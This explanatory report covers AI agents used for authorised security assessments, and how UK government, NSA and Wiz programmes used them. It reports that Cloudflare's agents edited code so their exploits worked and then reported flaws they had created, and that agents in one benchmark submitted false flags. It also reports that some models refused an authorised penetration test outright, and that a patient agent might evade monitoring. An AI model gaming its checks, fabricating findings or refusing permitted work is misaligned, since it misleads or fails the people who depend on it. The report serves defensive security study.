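# Using AI models to carry out automated security assessments of organisations

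## What is a security assessment, and why automate it with AI?

A security assessment is an authorised search for vulnerabilities in an organisation's systems, ending in a report. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, configuration or permissions that lets someone do something they should not be able to do, such as read another customer's invoices or run commands on a company's server. *CHECK penetration testing*, a page from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares the assessment to a medical health check, which aims to find problems while they can still be treated. People have done this work for decades using conventional software, and AI agents now do a growing share of it. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions, using tools and reading the results.

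Every assessment has a scope, which is the set of systems and actions that the owner has authorised. The same actions outside that scope are an attack. Under the UK government guidance *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, a team that wants to test another company's software as part of its own service also needs that company's explicit consent.

Each weakness that the assessors report is a finding, whether or not it later proves real. Some findings come with an exploit: an input, a program or a series of steps that uses the flaw and so proves it exists. Severity is how much damage a flaw could do, and assessors usually rate it low, medium, high or critical. Triage is deciding which findings are real, how serious they are and which to fix first, and it can shorten the list considerably. For example, independent researchers made 231 submissions in 2025 to a US programme for reporting flaws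 in defence contractors' websites, and the DOD Cyber Crime Center's *Defense Industrial Base Vulnerability Disclosure Program (DIB-VDP)* (2026) records 128 actionable reports for that year.

### Scanners, penetration tests and red-team exercises

A scanner is a conventional program that checks systems or code against fixed rules or a list of known flaws. For example, it might compare the version of a web server's software with a catalogue of versions that have published flaws, or search source code for places where text typed by a user goes straight into a database query. Scanners quickly and cheaply produce a list of potential weaknesses, which is often long. Most scanners don't determine whether an attacker could use any of these weaknesses.

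In a penetration test, the tester tries to exploit flaws as an attacker would, within agreed limits. The tester usually starts with a scanner, then attacks what looks promising. According to *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, the customer gets a report at the end that explains how severe the weaknesses are and how easily someone could exploit them, with a summary for managers and enough detail for the technical team to plan repairs.

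A red-team exercise tests an organisation's defenders as well as its systems. The team picks a goal, such as reaching the payroll database, and pursues it quietly, with the knowledge of senior managers but not of the IT staff. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, calls this covert testing. Its purpose is to show how much damage an intruder could cause, so the team normally gets in through the most basic flaws and does not try to list the rest. Staying hidden also makes the work slow and expensive. The results are little use as a list of repairs, but they show how far the team got by one or two routes and whether anyone noticed, which no scanner can do.

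### Three vantage points

What an assessment can find depends heavily on where the assessor starts.

Reading source code gives an assessor the widest view of the software itself. The assessor can follow any path through the program, including obscure ones that an outsider would take months to find, without disturbing any running system. But source code alone does not show how an administrator has configured the live servers, whether a firewall blocks the route to a flaw, or whether the organisation still runs the program.

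Probing from the internet shows what a stranger could reach. The assessor searches public records such as domain registrations, works out which machines respond and what services they run, and tests those services for weaknesses. This can reveal forgotten servers and exposed login pages, and any flaw confirmed this way is reachable from the internet. But the assessor can't see anything behind the firewall or the login page, or any part of a program that the tests don't trigger.

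The last vantage point is inside the network, with an ordinary user's account. Scarfone and colleagues describe the assessor as playing either a trusted insider or an attacker who has already broken in, and trying to gain an administrator's privileges. The test measures how much an attacker could do with one stolen password. It doesn't measure how hard the password would be to steal, and it may miss flaws that only other kinds of user can exploit. Scarfone and colleagues note that when an organisation wants both external and internal tests, the external one usually comes first, so that the assessors don't bring inside knowledge to it.

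The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recently tried two of these positions on a staging copy of its own cloud research platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that an AI agent reading the source code produced the most "high" and "critical" findings, but an experienced engineer judged many of them less serious than rated or not exploitable in practice. A second agent, which started with an ordinary researcher's access, found an attack chain, which is a series of weaknesses used one after another to reach something that none of them exposes alone. The chain reached other users' data in five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

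The vantage point may not explain the whole difference. AISI's engineers had put more work into setting up the second agent, and some of the false alarms concerned problems that other parts of the same codebase already dealt with, which a more thorough reader could have checked. Still, actually fetching the forbidden data is much stronger evidence of a flaw than reading a suspicious line of code.

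### Precision and coverage

Two numbers describe how good an assessment is. Precision is the share of reported findings that are real. Coverage is the share of the real flaws in scope that the assessment found; statisticians call it recall. Suppose an organisation has 20 real flaws and the report lists 10 findings, of which 8 are real:

- precision = 8 ÷ 10 = 80%
- coverage = 8 ÷ 20 = 40%

The reader of that report sees a mostly accurate document. Twelve flaws are still there.

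Anyone with enough time can measure precision by checking each finding. Coverage is harder to measure because it requires the total number of real flaws, which nobody knows for a working organisation. Researchers therefore test tools on code whose flaws they already know. OpenAI's security agent Aardvark found 92% of the flaws in code repositories seeded with known vulnerabilities, according to *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, a briefing from CERT-EU, the cyber security service of the EU institutions. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) tested two rule-based code scanners, Semgrep Pro and CodeQL, on a new kind of software, programs that run AI agents on a user's own machine. Semgrep Pro caught 21.7% of the flaws already disclosed in that software, and CodeQL caught 13.8%. These results come from different code with different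 flaws, so they can't be used to rank Aardvark against the scanners, but they show how widely coverage can vary. Both tests also leave out any flaws that nobody had discovered yet.

This matters most when a report is empty. With no findings, there is no precision to calculate, and the report amounts to a claim that the assessment's coverage was good enough to find any flaws that existed. That claim can be weak. If an assessor has a 40% chance of finding any given flaw, an organisation has three flaws, and each find is independent of the others, the chance of missing all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. At 90% per flaw, it drops to 0.1%. In real systems, misses tend to come together (an assessor who never gets past the login page misses everything behind it), so the chance of a false all-clear is usually higher than this calculation suggests. An empty report therefore means little without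 a record of what the assessor looked at, from which vantage point, and how often the same method finds known flaws.

### Why most organisations are rarely tested

Most organisations do not get even a flawed assessment in a given year. DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an official British government survey of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities, found that 13% of the businesses and 7% of the charities had carried out penetration testing over twelve months. Vulnerability audits were a little more common, at 18% and 10%, but "audit" is a loose term here, since their most common element was a check on whether the organisation had a security strategy. Size explains part of this, as a firm with four employees and a rented website may not have much to test. The survey also does not suggest that every organisation should do everything on its list.

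Price explains another part, although reliable figures are scarce. When the US health department proposed making penetration tests compulsory for organisations that handle medical records, it estimated that a test would take 2 to 10 hours at about $120 an hour, or $240 to $1,200 in all. Secure Ideas' *Solicited Public Comment on HIPAA Security Rule NPRM* objected that tests take much longer and cost more per hour, and that the estimate holds only for a minority of the organisations affected. Secure Ideas sells penetration tests and so has an interest in the answer, but a thorough test of even a modest network does usually take more than a day or so. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) reports that about 71% of projects are squeezed into a single week, and attributes this to hourly billing.

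Demand for skilled penetration testers far exceeds supply, according to *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026). Papers on automating their work often open with this claim, but British data are more mixed. In *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025*, a government study with fieldwork from 2024, 30% of businesses lacked advanced skills, which include penetration testing and forensic analysis. Yet the yearly shortfall of cyber security workers of all kinds had dropped to about 3,800, from 11,100 two reports earlier, and advertised vacancies for core security jobs fell by a third in 2024. For small firms, a lack of testers may be less of a problem than affording one or telling a good one from a bad one. Among businesses that outsource some of their security, 23% were not confident they could judge whether the provider was worth the money.

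Even a good test goes out of date. MHCLG's *How to arrange and manage penetration tests*, the internal standard of the UK's housing and local government ministry, calls for a test at least every 12 months, with more after significant changes. But many software teams change their code every day, and a week of testing once a year leaves 51 weeks in which a new release can introduce a vulnerability or an administrator can misconfigure a server. Attackers have also become quicker. CERT-EU cites an estimate by Google that the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus seven, meaning that attacks now typically begin before a patch exists.

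Automation is the obvious response to these problems, and the explicit motive is often to reduce cost. *PentestChain* (Dunsin and Ghanem, 2026) describes an automated tester designed around free-tier language models so that organisations that can't afford the best models can still test often.

### What a language model adds to a scanner

Scanners are automatic already, and they are cheap. Their weakness is that somebody has to write each rule in advance.

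Automated scanners have trouble finding business-logic flaws, where every step works as the programmer wrote it but the result makes no sense for the business. *Testing for business logic*, an archived guide from OWASP, a long-standing web security foundation, gives the example of an online shop where a customer returns to the order summary, lowers the price of an item and checks out. In another example, a customer starts a purchase, collects loyalty points for it and then cancels, and the tester checks whether the shop takes the points back. A scanner may not distinguish these from ordinary purchases. The guide concluded that scanners could not detect such flaws and that automating the tests was impossible.

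*ABSENTIA* (2026), a paper on flaws in access control, explains the difficulty with two web pages that both require a login. One has a flaw that a standard rule can catch by tracing data from where it enters the program to where it does harm. The other returns an invoice to any logged-in user who requests it, without checking that the invoice belongs to that user. Spotting the missing check requires understanding that invoices have owners, because nothing on the page is malformed, and the rules for who owns what differ between applications. A language model can often infer those rules from the names used in the code and the behaviour of neighbouring pages, much as a human reviewer would.

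*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) says a language model needs three additions to become an agent: tools to act with, feedback from the results, and a memory that lasts through the job. The software that supplies them, along with instructions and sometimes sub-agents, is called the scaffold. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes how an agent reviews code. The model forms a hypothesis about a possible flaw, picks a tool to test it, such as a file search or a run of the program, and revises the hypothesis based on the result.

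The other gain is that AI models can connect weaknesses. One server might reveal an employee's username while another allows unlimited guesses at a password. A scanner would list these as two minor items, perhaps in separate reports, but together they may give an attacker a way in. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, on a British pilot that searched government code, reports that AI models traced vulnerabilities across the boundaries between services, which traditional scanners cannot do. CERT-EU saw the same ability in its own experimental agents, which could interact with a live application and chain flaws of different types.

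Scanners can find many more flaws once an expert has studied a particular kind of program and written rules for it. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* reports that new rules written for the software under study raised Semgrep's coverage of flaws held back for testing from 21.7% to 66.8%, and CodeQL's from 13.8% to 75.1%. Access control was among the categories that improved most. Agents have the greatest advantage over scanners where no expert has done this work, which is the case for most of the software that organisations write for themselves. However, *ABSENTIA* found that agents wander through an application and overlook flaws unless they have a systematic way to cover it.

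Of 167 professional testers who answered a survey for *Beyond Automation* (2026), 159 had used language-model tools in their work in the previous year, and more than half of those relied mainly on general coding agents such as Claude Code. The respondents had a median of three years' experience, so the results may not hold for more experienced testers. CERT-EU warns that models sometimes invent vulnerabilities or misjudge their severity, and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre found that agents generate candidate findings far faster than people can validate them. For the organisation being assessed, the expert hours saved on searching therefore go into triage.

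## How does an AI agent assess one organisation?

An AI agent goes through roughly the same stages as a human penetration tester. It receives the scope, maps the systems, guesses where flaws might be, tests those guesses and looks for ways to combine the weaknesses it finds. Then it checks the findings, rates them and writes a report. The model makes the judgements, while ordinary software sends the requests, runs the programs and stores the results. The stages overlap, because a password found late in the job can let the agent return to a route it had abandoned.

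AWS and Cloudflare have described their systems in enough detail to follow stage by stage. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers customers an agent that tests live web applications. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, built a system to search its own source code and described it in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and its sequel, *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026).

### Receiving the scope

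The organisation first sets the scope. The NCSC recommends starting with systems that face the internet, according to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. Somebody then turns the scope into instructions for the model and sets up its accounts and network access. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), several agents tested a university's computer science networks, with a scope of about 8,000 machines. One of the researchers watched the agents at all times and could stop them.

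A model can misread a written scope or lose track of it during a long run, so firm limits have to come from ordinary controls such as firewalls and account permissions. The agent also has to log in. AWS combines model reasoning with fixed code to find the sign-in page, enter the supplied credentials and keep the session open.

Models sometimes refuse to start an assessment because developers train them to decline requests that look like hacking, and an authorised test looks much like an attack. In the university study, the coding agent Claude Code and a penetration-testing agent called MAPTA both refused the task and found nothing. ARTEMIS, the researchers' own agent, ran on the same models without a refusal. Cloudflare saw a model refuse to examine a project and then agree after an unrelated change to the project's environment. An empty report can therefore also mean that the agent refused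 the task.

### Mapping the systems

On a live network, conventional tools do most of the mapping by listing the machines that respond, the services they run and the pages they serve. The model then decides which of these to investigate. AWS starts with a network scanner and adds a code scanner if the customer supplies source code.

Cloudflare's mapping agents work from the code alone. They divide a program into subsystems, read each one and write a document describing how to build the program, where outside data enters it and where trusted parts meet untrusted ones. Every later agent receives this document. Cloudflare's checking agent went from rejecting 40% of findings to rejecting 11%, which Cloudflare attributes to better information from the mapping stage. The checking agent is also a model, so the drop doesn't prove that precision rose by the same amount.

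An agent that reads code may not need a scanner as well. One team in the UK government's code-scanning pilot ran scanners first and gave the model their output as leads. Cloudflare connected the scanner Semgrep to its system, but in a month of runs the agents never used it and instead read and ran the code themselves. An agent that starts outside a network has no code to read, so it probably depends more on scanners.

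Mistakes at this stage affect the rest of the assessment, since the agent will not test a system that is missing from its map. Incalmo, another agent in the university study, follows a rigid sequence of tasks. It stalled during the initial survey and found nothing.

### Forming and testing hypotheses

The model next turns the map into specific guesses, each usually about one kind of flaw in one place. Cloudflare found that a model wanders when told to find vulnerabilities in a whole repository, but behaves much more like a human researcher when told to look for one kind of flaw in one function and given a description of the surrounding system. Agents also tend to keep looking for the kinds of flaw they have already found, so Cloudflare's system sends them back to areas they did not cover thoroughly. To improve coverage, AWS works through a fixed list of common flaws before asking the model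 for tests that suit the particular application.

How an agent tests a guess depends on the target. On a website, a tool might send an unusual request and record the response for the model to read. Cloudflare's agents write a small program that should trigger the suspected flaw and run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a crash does no harm. If nothing happens, the model revises its guess and tries again. According to Cloudflare, the sandbox improved the quality of findings more than any other change. Across 128 repositories, the agents still filed 25,472 requests for missing tools, machines or configuration files.

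*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* examined 200 failed runs by five agents. In 42% of them, the agent lacked a tool or some knowledge, typed a command incorrectly or misread the output. In the other 58%, the agent had adequate tools but forgot a password it had found earlier, spent all its effort on one route, kept surveying without ever attacking, or completed several steps without connecting them.

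Better tooling fixed a larger share of failures on short tasks than on long ones. It fixed 68% of the failures on web challenges that took one to three steps, but 79% remained on a practice Windows network of five machines, where an attack took five to ten steps. On another practice machine, an agent recovered a scrambled password and made 47 attempts to crack it. By then its history had grown so long that it never reconsidered the approach. A newer agent from the same researchers gave up on cracking the password and found a flaw in how the site compared passwords.

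Reference material can also make an agent perform worse. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* tested six penetration-testing agents without their knowledge bases, and three of them scored significantly higher, mainly because the information they had been retrieving was about systems unlike the target and led them to pursue the wrong kind of attack. But knowledge bases reliably helped when they contained tested exploits for specific known flaws.

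Some errors come from the ordinary software around the model. Cloudflare found that a model provider's error message sometimes arrives as a normal reply, so its system recorded failed runs as runs that had found no problems. It now treats any search that ends without findings as suspicious and reruns it.

### Building an attack chain

The agent builds an attack chain by considering what each confirmed weakness provides, such as a password, a file or access to another machine, and whether this makes another attack possible. A database can hold the list of machines and passwords, but the model has to identify which combinations make an attack possible. The agent in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* reconsiders abandoned routes whenever it finds a new password that might make one of them usable.

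Many agents fail to combine several vulnerabilities into one attack. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, only 16.67% of the runs that tested chained vulnerabilities completed the chain. The rest missed one of the flaws or could not combine them. The study's main comparison used DeepSeek-V3.2, and stronger models do better. Cloudflare tried several leading models and found that most would identify an interesting bug, describe why it mattered and then stop. But Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave Cloudflare through a restricted programme, could combine several minor bugs into one serious exploit.

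A chain also has to start somewhere an attacker can reach. Cloudflare uses a separate agent to check this by tracing whether data from outside the system can reach the flaw, and considers this the most important stage.

### Checking, rating and reporting

Models produce false findings that look convincing. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* tested whether agents could retrieve a "flag", a hidden string of text that proves a successful break-in. Of the 13 purpose-built systems, 8 reported a false one at least once. Cloudflare's agents sometimes edited the source code so that their exploit would work, then reported the flaw they had created. Cloudflare therefore runs each exploit against an untouched copy of the code and has a second agent try to disprove the finding.

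AWS has a model rate the severity of a flaw using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard method that turns facts about the flaw, such as whether an attacker needs an account, into a score from 0 to 10. The score can still be wrong for a particular organisation, for example if it switched off the affected program years ago. One of Cloudflare's agents searches the company's internal wiki, repair tickets and configuration files to judge whether an attacker could use a flaw in practice.

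The same flaw may also appear many times under different descriptions. Of 13,841 findings in Cloudflare's central system, 5,442 were duplicates. Repeated runs produce more duplicates, but they also find more flaws because results vary from run to run. A single run of Cloudflare's early version found only about half the bugs that several runs found together. AWS suggests combining findings from multiple runs for the same reason.

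Writing the report is the easiest part. Cloudflare uses a plain script for it, with no model at all.

### The AI Security Institute's test of its own cloud platform

In the 2026 cloud exercise mentioned earlier, AISI tried three versions of this process on itself. Over two weeks, its engineering, security and cyber teams used a range of leading models to search for misconfigurations in a staging copy of its platform. The copy had the same defences and monitoring as the live platform, but no real data and no users to disrupt.

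The exercise assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's command-line access to a virtual machine. This could be a dishonest employee or an outsider with a stolen login. The attacker's goals were to gain further permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. AISI tried three methods, each of which took more human work to set up than the one before:

- **Source-code review:** staff pointed a commercial coding agent at a private repository and told it to act as a security reviewer.
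- **Autonomous probing:** an agent started with a researcher's access to the staging platform and tried to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read. AISI built this test with Inspect, its open-source software for evaluating models.
- **Human direction:** a security researcher worked with a commercial coding agent, approved each action before it ran and followed the best leads by hand while the model continued searching.

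The five-step chain exploited a flaw in how the platform isolated its environment. Autonomous probing and human direction both uncovered this flaw. By combining five independent steps, an ordinary user could gain extra permissions, move sideways through the platform and reach other users' data and running work without those users clicking on anything. AISI has since fixed the flaw, and its account leaves out the individual steps.

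One model found the chain for under £150 in tokens, and tokens for the whole exercise cost under £1,000. These figures leave out staff time, which probably cost far more because three teams were involved. The models might have found more flaws with a larger token budget, but with diminishing returns. In separate tests of agents on cyber tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. If the same pattern held here, the improvement gained by raising spending from £150 to £300 would cost another £300 to repeat.

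Of the three methods, the source-code review needed the least preparation, almost none, and produced the most reports rated high or critical. But sorting the real problems from the noise took more human time than either of the other methods. AISI's most experienced engineers did this work, because recognising that a reported weakness is a deliberate design choice requires knowing the platform. AISI passed some of the reports through a second model first, but its engineers still had to check the results. AISI gives no hours for any of the methods, so the size of the difference is unknown.

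The exercise also tested AISI's monitoring. A basic commercial alerting system flagged nothing the autonomous agent did. A more advanced system, which combined scans of the cloud environment with a small sensor program on the machines, flagged some of the agent's behaviour, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials and unexpected traffic from the staging platform. Both activities are fairly easy to detect, and a more patient agent might have escaped notice.

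### Why the scaffold matters

Every model that AISI tried found something worth fixing. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre likewise concluded from its pilot that the structure around the model matters more than the choice between leading models. Much of the reason is the limited size of the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Every file the agent reads and every result it receives uses up some of that window. Cloudflare estimates that a single agent session on a program of 100,000 lines can usefully cover perhaps 0.1% of the places an attacker might target before the window fills. Accuracy falls well before the window is full. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* measured a model's accuracy at 94% with its window 40% full, 78% at 60% and 61% at 80%.

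Sub-agents help because each has its own context window. Cloudflare typically runs around fifty searching agents at once and keeps each window less than a quarter full. If an agent notices something interesting outside its task, it can carry on with its own work and start another agent to investigate.

For long jobs, the scaffold can summarise its progress, clear the model's context window and resume. Lin and colleagues ran GPT-5 in five scaffolds and scored them on the number, severity and difficulty of their findings. ARTEMIS, which uses such summaries, scored 53.2. Codex and CyAgent stopped within two hours and scored 38.6 and 19.4, while MAPTA and Incalmo found nothing. The researchers designed ARTEMIS themselves, and it differs from the others in several ways, so the summaries may account for only part of the gap.

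Summaries can drop a detail that matters ten steps later, so some scaffolds keep important facts in a database outside the model. The agent in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* stores every machine, service and password it discovers and shows the model only the entries relevant to the current step. Using the same model, it solved 54% of a set of web challenges with a bare command line and 85% with added tools, planning and memory. Memory, which was added last, accounted for 8 points of the 31-percentage-point gain. A database also protects against crashes. When one of Cloudflare's runs fails, it loses only the tasks in progress.

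Separate checking stages help because an agent tends to approve its own work. Cloudflare's checking agent has different instructions from the agents that search, and it cannot submit findings of its own, so its only job is to look for errors. Cloudflare found this far more effective than telling one agent to be careful.

However, a more elaborate scaffold is not always better. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, three of the top six systems on easy and medium tasks used a single agent. Two general coding agents with very simple instructions also beat most of the systems designed for penetration testing. Better models also make some scaffolding unnecessary. When five older penetration-testing agents switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5, the gap between the best and worst on web challenges shrank from 12 percentage points to 9.

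These results come mostly from small, self-contained challenges, where a single agent can often fit the whole problem in its context window. An organisation's codebase or network does not fit, so the case for dividing the work is stronger there. However, most of the evidence comes from organisations describing their own systems, not from controlled comparisons. Cloudflare, whose scaffold has eight stages, advises others to start with three (mapping, searching and independent checking) and to add another only when the lack of it slows them down.

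## Who has used AI to check many organisations, and what did they find?

The three best-documented programmes are a series of British government hackathons, a US National Security Agency (NSA) scheme for defence contractors, and Scan for Good, a free service from the cloud security company Wiz. They differ in where the assessor started, how much of the work a language model did and what counted as a finding.

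| | UK government hackathons | NSA penetration testing | Scan for Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | Nine government organisations | About 200 defence contractors in the first year | Hospitals, a rail operator, a municipality and others (no total) |
| Vantage point | Public source code | Mainly inside the network | The internet |
| Tools | Leading language models in scaffolds built by each team | NodeZero, which runs pre-written attacks | Wiz Red Agent, an AI agent |
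| Published count | 407 findings | Over 50,000 vulnerabilities | "Hundreds" of fixed exposures |
| Who checked | Government staff | NodeZero itself | Wiz researchers |
| Fixed | All critical findings | Over 70% | Only fixed exposures counted |
| Missing figures | Repositories searched, false alarms, severity breakdown | False alarms, severity breakdown | Organisations tested, false alarms, unfixed exposures |

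### The British government hackathons

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and Britain's science and technology department, held weekly in-person hackathons for about a month in 2026. Teams used leading AI models to search the code of nine government organisations, with help from AISI and NCSC specialists. The centre provided access to the models and let teams build their own scaffolds. Each week, the teams built on what had worked best so far.

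All the code was already public, because the British government publishes new source code by default, with some exceptions. This made the hackathons easy to arrange, since departments had checked the code thoroughly before publishing it and could send it to AI companies with little further review. Those checks may also have removed some flaws, in which case closed government code could be in worse condition. Anyone could have run the same search on the public code, so any serious flaw was urgent.

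The centre describes three of the approaches. One team passed each repository through a chain of six agents, called triage, validator, auditor, tracer, judge and summary. Each agent challenged the previous agent's conclusions. One agent downgraded a finding after discovering that the service had a backup mechanism. The agents worked without supervision. A member of the team then checked every line, confirmed that the flaw was exposed, removed false alarms and decided which findings to escalate.

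Another team began with four conventional scanners. Gitleaks looks for passwords and keys that developers have left in code, Trivy looks for components with known flaws, Semgrep matches suspicious patterns, and Hadolint checks the files that package a program for deployment. Their combined output was a ranked list of leads, which a model followed up by checking the source code against standard catalogues of software weaknesses. Sub-agents then tried to combine the findings into attack chains, with one sub-agent for each possible chain, and a last stage confirmed which findings were viable. Cloudflare's agents, by contrast, ignored the scanner they had. Starting from scanner output gives the model an orderly way through a large codebase, but it may also draw attention away from places where the scanners found nothing.

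A third department wrote five "Skills" for Anthropic's Claude models. A Skill is a reusable set of instructions and reference material that the model loads for a particular kind of task. These five condensed an audit of hundreds of services into a procedure that any staff member could run on any repository. Using the same procedure makes results from different repositories easier to compare, but any gap in the instructions would affect every assessment.

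The teams reported 407 findings, or about 45 per organisation, for £13,000 in tokens. The worst would have let an attacker get past a login, read private data or run commands on a government machine. Some findings were already known, and other defences made up for them, but the centre does not say how many were new. It reports that departments fixed every critical weakness, patched the high-risk issues they judged exploitable, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* opens by stating that the government patched hundreds of vulnerabilities, which is more than the centre claims.

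One of the flaws involved GitHub Actions, an automation service from the code-hosting site GitHub. A developer writes a workflow, a list of commands, and GitHub runs it on a temporary machine whenever a chosen event occurs. In a repository behind an important government digital service, an old workflow ran when somebody posted a specially structured comment on a proposed code change. The workflow copied text from the comment into its deployment settings, and a later step executed that text as a command. GitHub's protections against code changes from unknown contributors did not apply because the workflow was triggered by a comment, not by the code change.

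An outsider could therefore run commands on the machine and perhaps steal the access tokens it held. Those tokens might have let the outsider approve code changes or alter the list of trusted contributors. The flaw was in the system that builds and releases the service, so someone testing only the public website would probably have missed it. The centre does not say which team found the flaw or whether a conventional scanner had already flagged it.

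It also gives no results by method, so it is unclear whether the six agents did better than the scanner-led pipeline. It doesn't give the number of repositories searched, the number of false alarms or the hours staff spent checking. The centre announced a second phase with more departments, more models and closed code, but does not appear to have published any results from that phase by early December 2026.

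### The NSA's tests of defence contractors

The NSA's Continuous Autonomous Penetration Testing programme is free to companies that have a US Department of Defense contract or access to the department's non-public information. Horizon3.ai, which sells automated penetration testing, supplies the tool, NodeZero. The two organisations ran a pilot in 2023 and launched the programme in 2024.

Small companies are the main audience. Infosecurity Magazine's *1000 DoD Contractors Now Covered by NSA’s Free Cyber Services Program* (2025) reports that the US defence supply chain has about 300,000 companies and that 80% of them are small businesses, many with outsourced IT and hardly any IT staff. Defense One's *Small defense firms are tempting targets for nation-state hackers* describes a photograph that Bailey Bickley, who leads the NSA's work with these companies, used to illustrate the problem at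 the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. It shows the cluttered headquarters of a contractor that makes custom radio equipment for the US military.

Contractors run the tests themselves. NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services* says they need no prior expertise and can choose whether NodeZero simulates an attack by an outsider or by a malicious insider with or without a login. After repairing a flaw, they can repeat the test to confirm that the attack no longer works.

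Bickley reported that in its first year the programme tested about 200 contractors for a total of 20,000 hours and found 50,000 vulnerabilities, more than 70% of which the contractors mitigated. That averages about 100 hours and 250 vulnerabilities per contractor. At a research company with several defence contracts, NodeZero took five minutes to reach a shared folder of more than three million files, some containing very sensitive information about nuclear-powered submarines and aircraft carriers.

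Many of the weaknesses were probably ordinary. Horizon3.ai's chief executive, Snehal Antani, told the same conference that NodeZero had captured most of the logins without exploiting software flaws or guessing or cracking passwords. When NodeZero took over an entire Windows domain, which gives control of all the accounts and machines that the company manages centrally, it did so in a median of 13 minutes and typically in five to seven steps. Infosecurity Magazine does not report how often NodeZero took over a domain.

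#### How much of NodeZero is a language model?

Language models do only a small part of the work in NodeZero, which the NSA calls an "AI powered platform". Horizon3.ai explains in *AI in Horizon3* that NodeZero maps the network and stores validated facts about it in a graph, a structure that records how items are connected. Software uses this graph to plan the attack. The attacks are fixed code that Horizon3.ai has tested in advance, and the company states that NodeZero never uses generative AI to create or run an exploit.

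NodeZero uses language models for narrower tasks. They search captured files for passwords, write summaries for executives, and use job roles and account names to judge which captured accounts are most valuable. They also suggest next steps when NodeZero is stuck and look for access-control flaws in web applications. NodeZero could probably still carry out most of a network test without them.

The first-year tests may have used language models even less than this. Antani said in August 2025 that Horizon3.ai and the NSA were still exploring how to use AI agents in the programme. The 50,000 vulnerabilities are therefore good evidence that automated testing can reach many small companies, but weak evidence about AI agents like those used in the British hackathons.

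#### Totals that don't match

Horizon3.ai's own totals are hard to reconcile with the NSA's. Gates (2025), in *From Patch Tuesday to Pentest Wednesday®*, an article on Horizon3.ai's website, reported more than 375,000 exploitable weaknesses across the defence sector. That is 7.5 times the figure that the NSA had announced a month earlier. The repairs differ as well:

- NSA: over 70% of 50,000 = at least 35,000 mitigated
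- Horizon3.ai: 9,244 critical + 7,259 high + 8,108 medium = 24,611 remediated, or about 7% of 375,000

Neither account defines what it counts. The larger total may cover a longer period, contractors outside the NSA's programme or many minor weaknesses. It may also count the same weakness every time a test finds it. Gates describes a contractor that tested about 200 machines every week and had 281 weaknesses at the start. A weakness left unfixed for a month would appear in about four of this contractor's reports.

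Within a month, the same contractor cut its weaknesses from 281 to 66 and its compromised logins from 708 to 32, and in the latest test NodeZero could no longer take over the domain. The vendor chose this success story, and NodeZero also measured the improvement, so flaws it can't detect would not appear in either count. But the case does show that NodeZero can quickly check whether each repair worked, which an annual penetration test can't do.

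Antani expected the programme to grow to 1,000 contractors in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's headline reported this as already achieved, but *Fortifying the Defense Industrial Base (DIB)*, Horizon3.ai's page about the programme, still listed 713 participants in August 2026. They had run 22,751 tests and mitigated 23,454 critical and high-severity weaknesses. The page also quotes Antani saying that participants closed 71% of critical findings within 30 days. The NSA's similar figure of "more than 70%" covers vulnerabilities of every severity and sets no deadline.

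The 713 participants are about 0.2% of the companies in the supply chain, and they all volunteered. Companies that sign up for a free test and run it repeatedly are probably more willing to fix what it finds than companies that never apply.

### Scan for Good

Google-owned Wiz announced Scan for Good in September 2026, with Google DeepMind as a partner and guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The service is for organisations that the public depends on but that often have little money for security, such as hospitals, utilities and charities. *Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities* (Geller, 2026) reports that it is free and that any infrastructure operator can apply.

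The main tool is the Wiz Red Agent, an AI agent that Wiz also sells. With authorisation, it examines public websites, applications and the interfaces programs use to exchange data. Luttwak and Nagli (2026) argue in *Scan for Good* that this kind of testing deserves more attention. They write that most publicity about AI and security has concerned models that find new flaws by reading code, while serious risks often come from combinations of settings, permissions and application behaviour that look harmless separately. Both work for Wiz, whose business is finding such combinations, but AISI's five-step chain is an independent example of the same problem.

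Wiz describes five cases from public-interest organisations:

- **A national archive** had left an administrator's key on a public web server. Anyone who found it could read, change or delete 8.8 million files.
- **A public hospital** had no access controls on a system that held staff contact details and ran a hospital-wide mobile alert channel. Anyone online could take control of the channel.
- **A private hospital** had an appointment-booking site that accepted unsafe file uploads. An attacker could use one to control a hospital server and see patients' clinical information.
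- **A municipality** ran a public data service that exposed personal, health and financial information about roughly 5,000 elderly people.
- **A public rail operator** had leaked a database containing active administrator sessions. An attacker could have used them to change routes, schedules and service announcements.

The programme also covers technology companies that many others depend on. At one data and AI company, the agent found that public workflows for automatically building and releasing software exposed the passwords for an internal issue tracker and a marketing database. The British government's flawed workflow was of the same kind. Two programmes with different vantage points therefore found serious flaws in such workflows, probably because they are often public and also hold powerful credentials.

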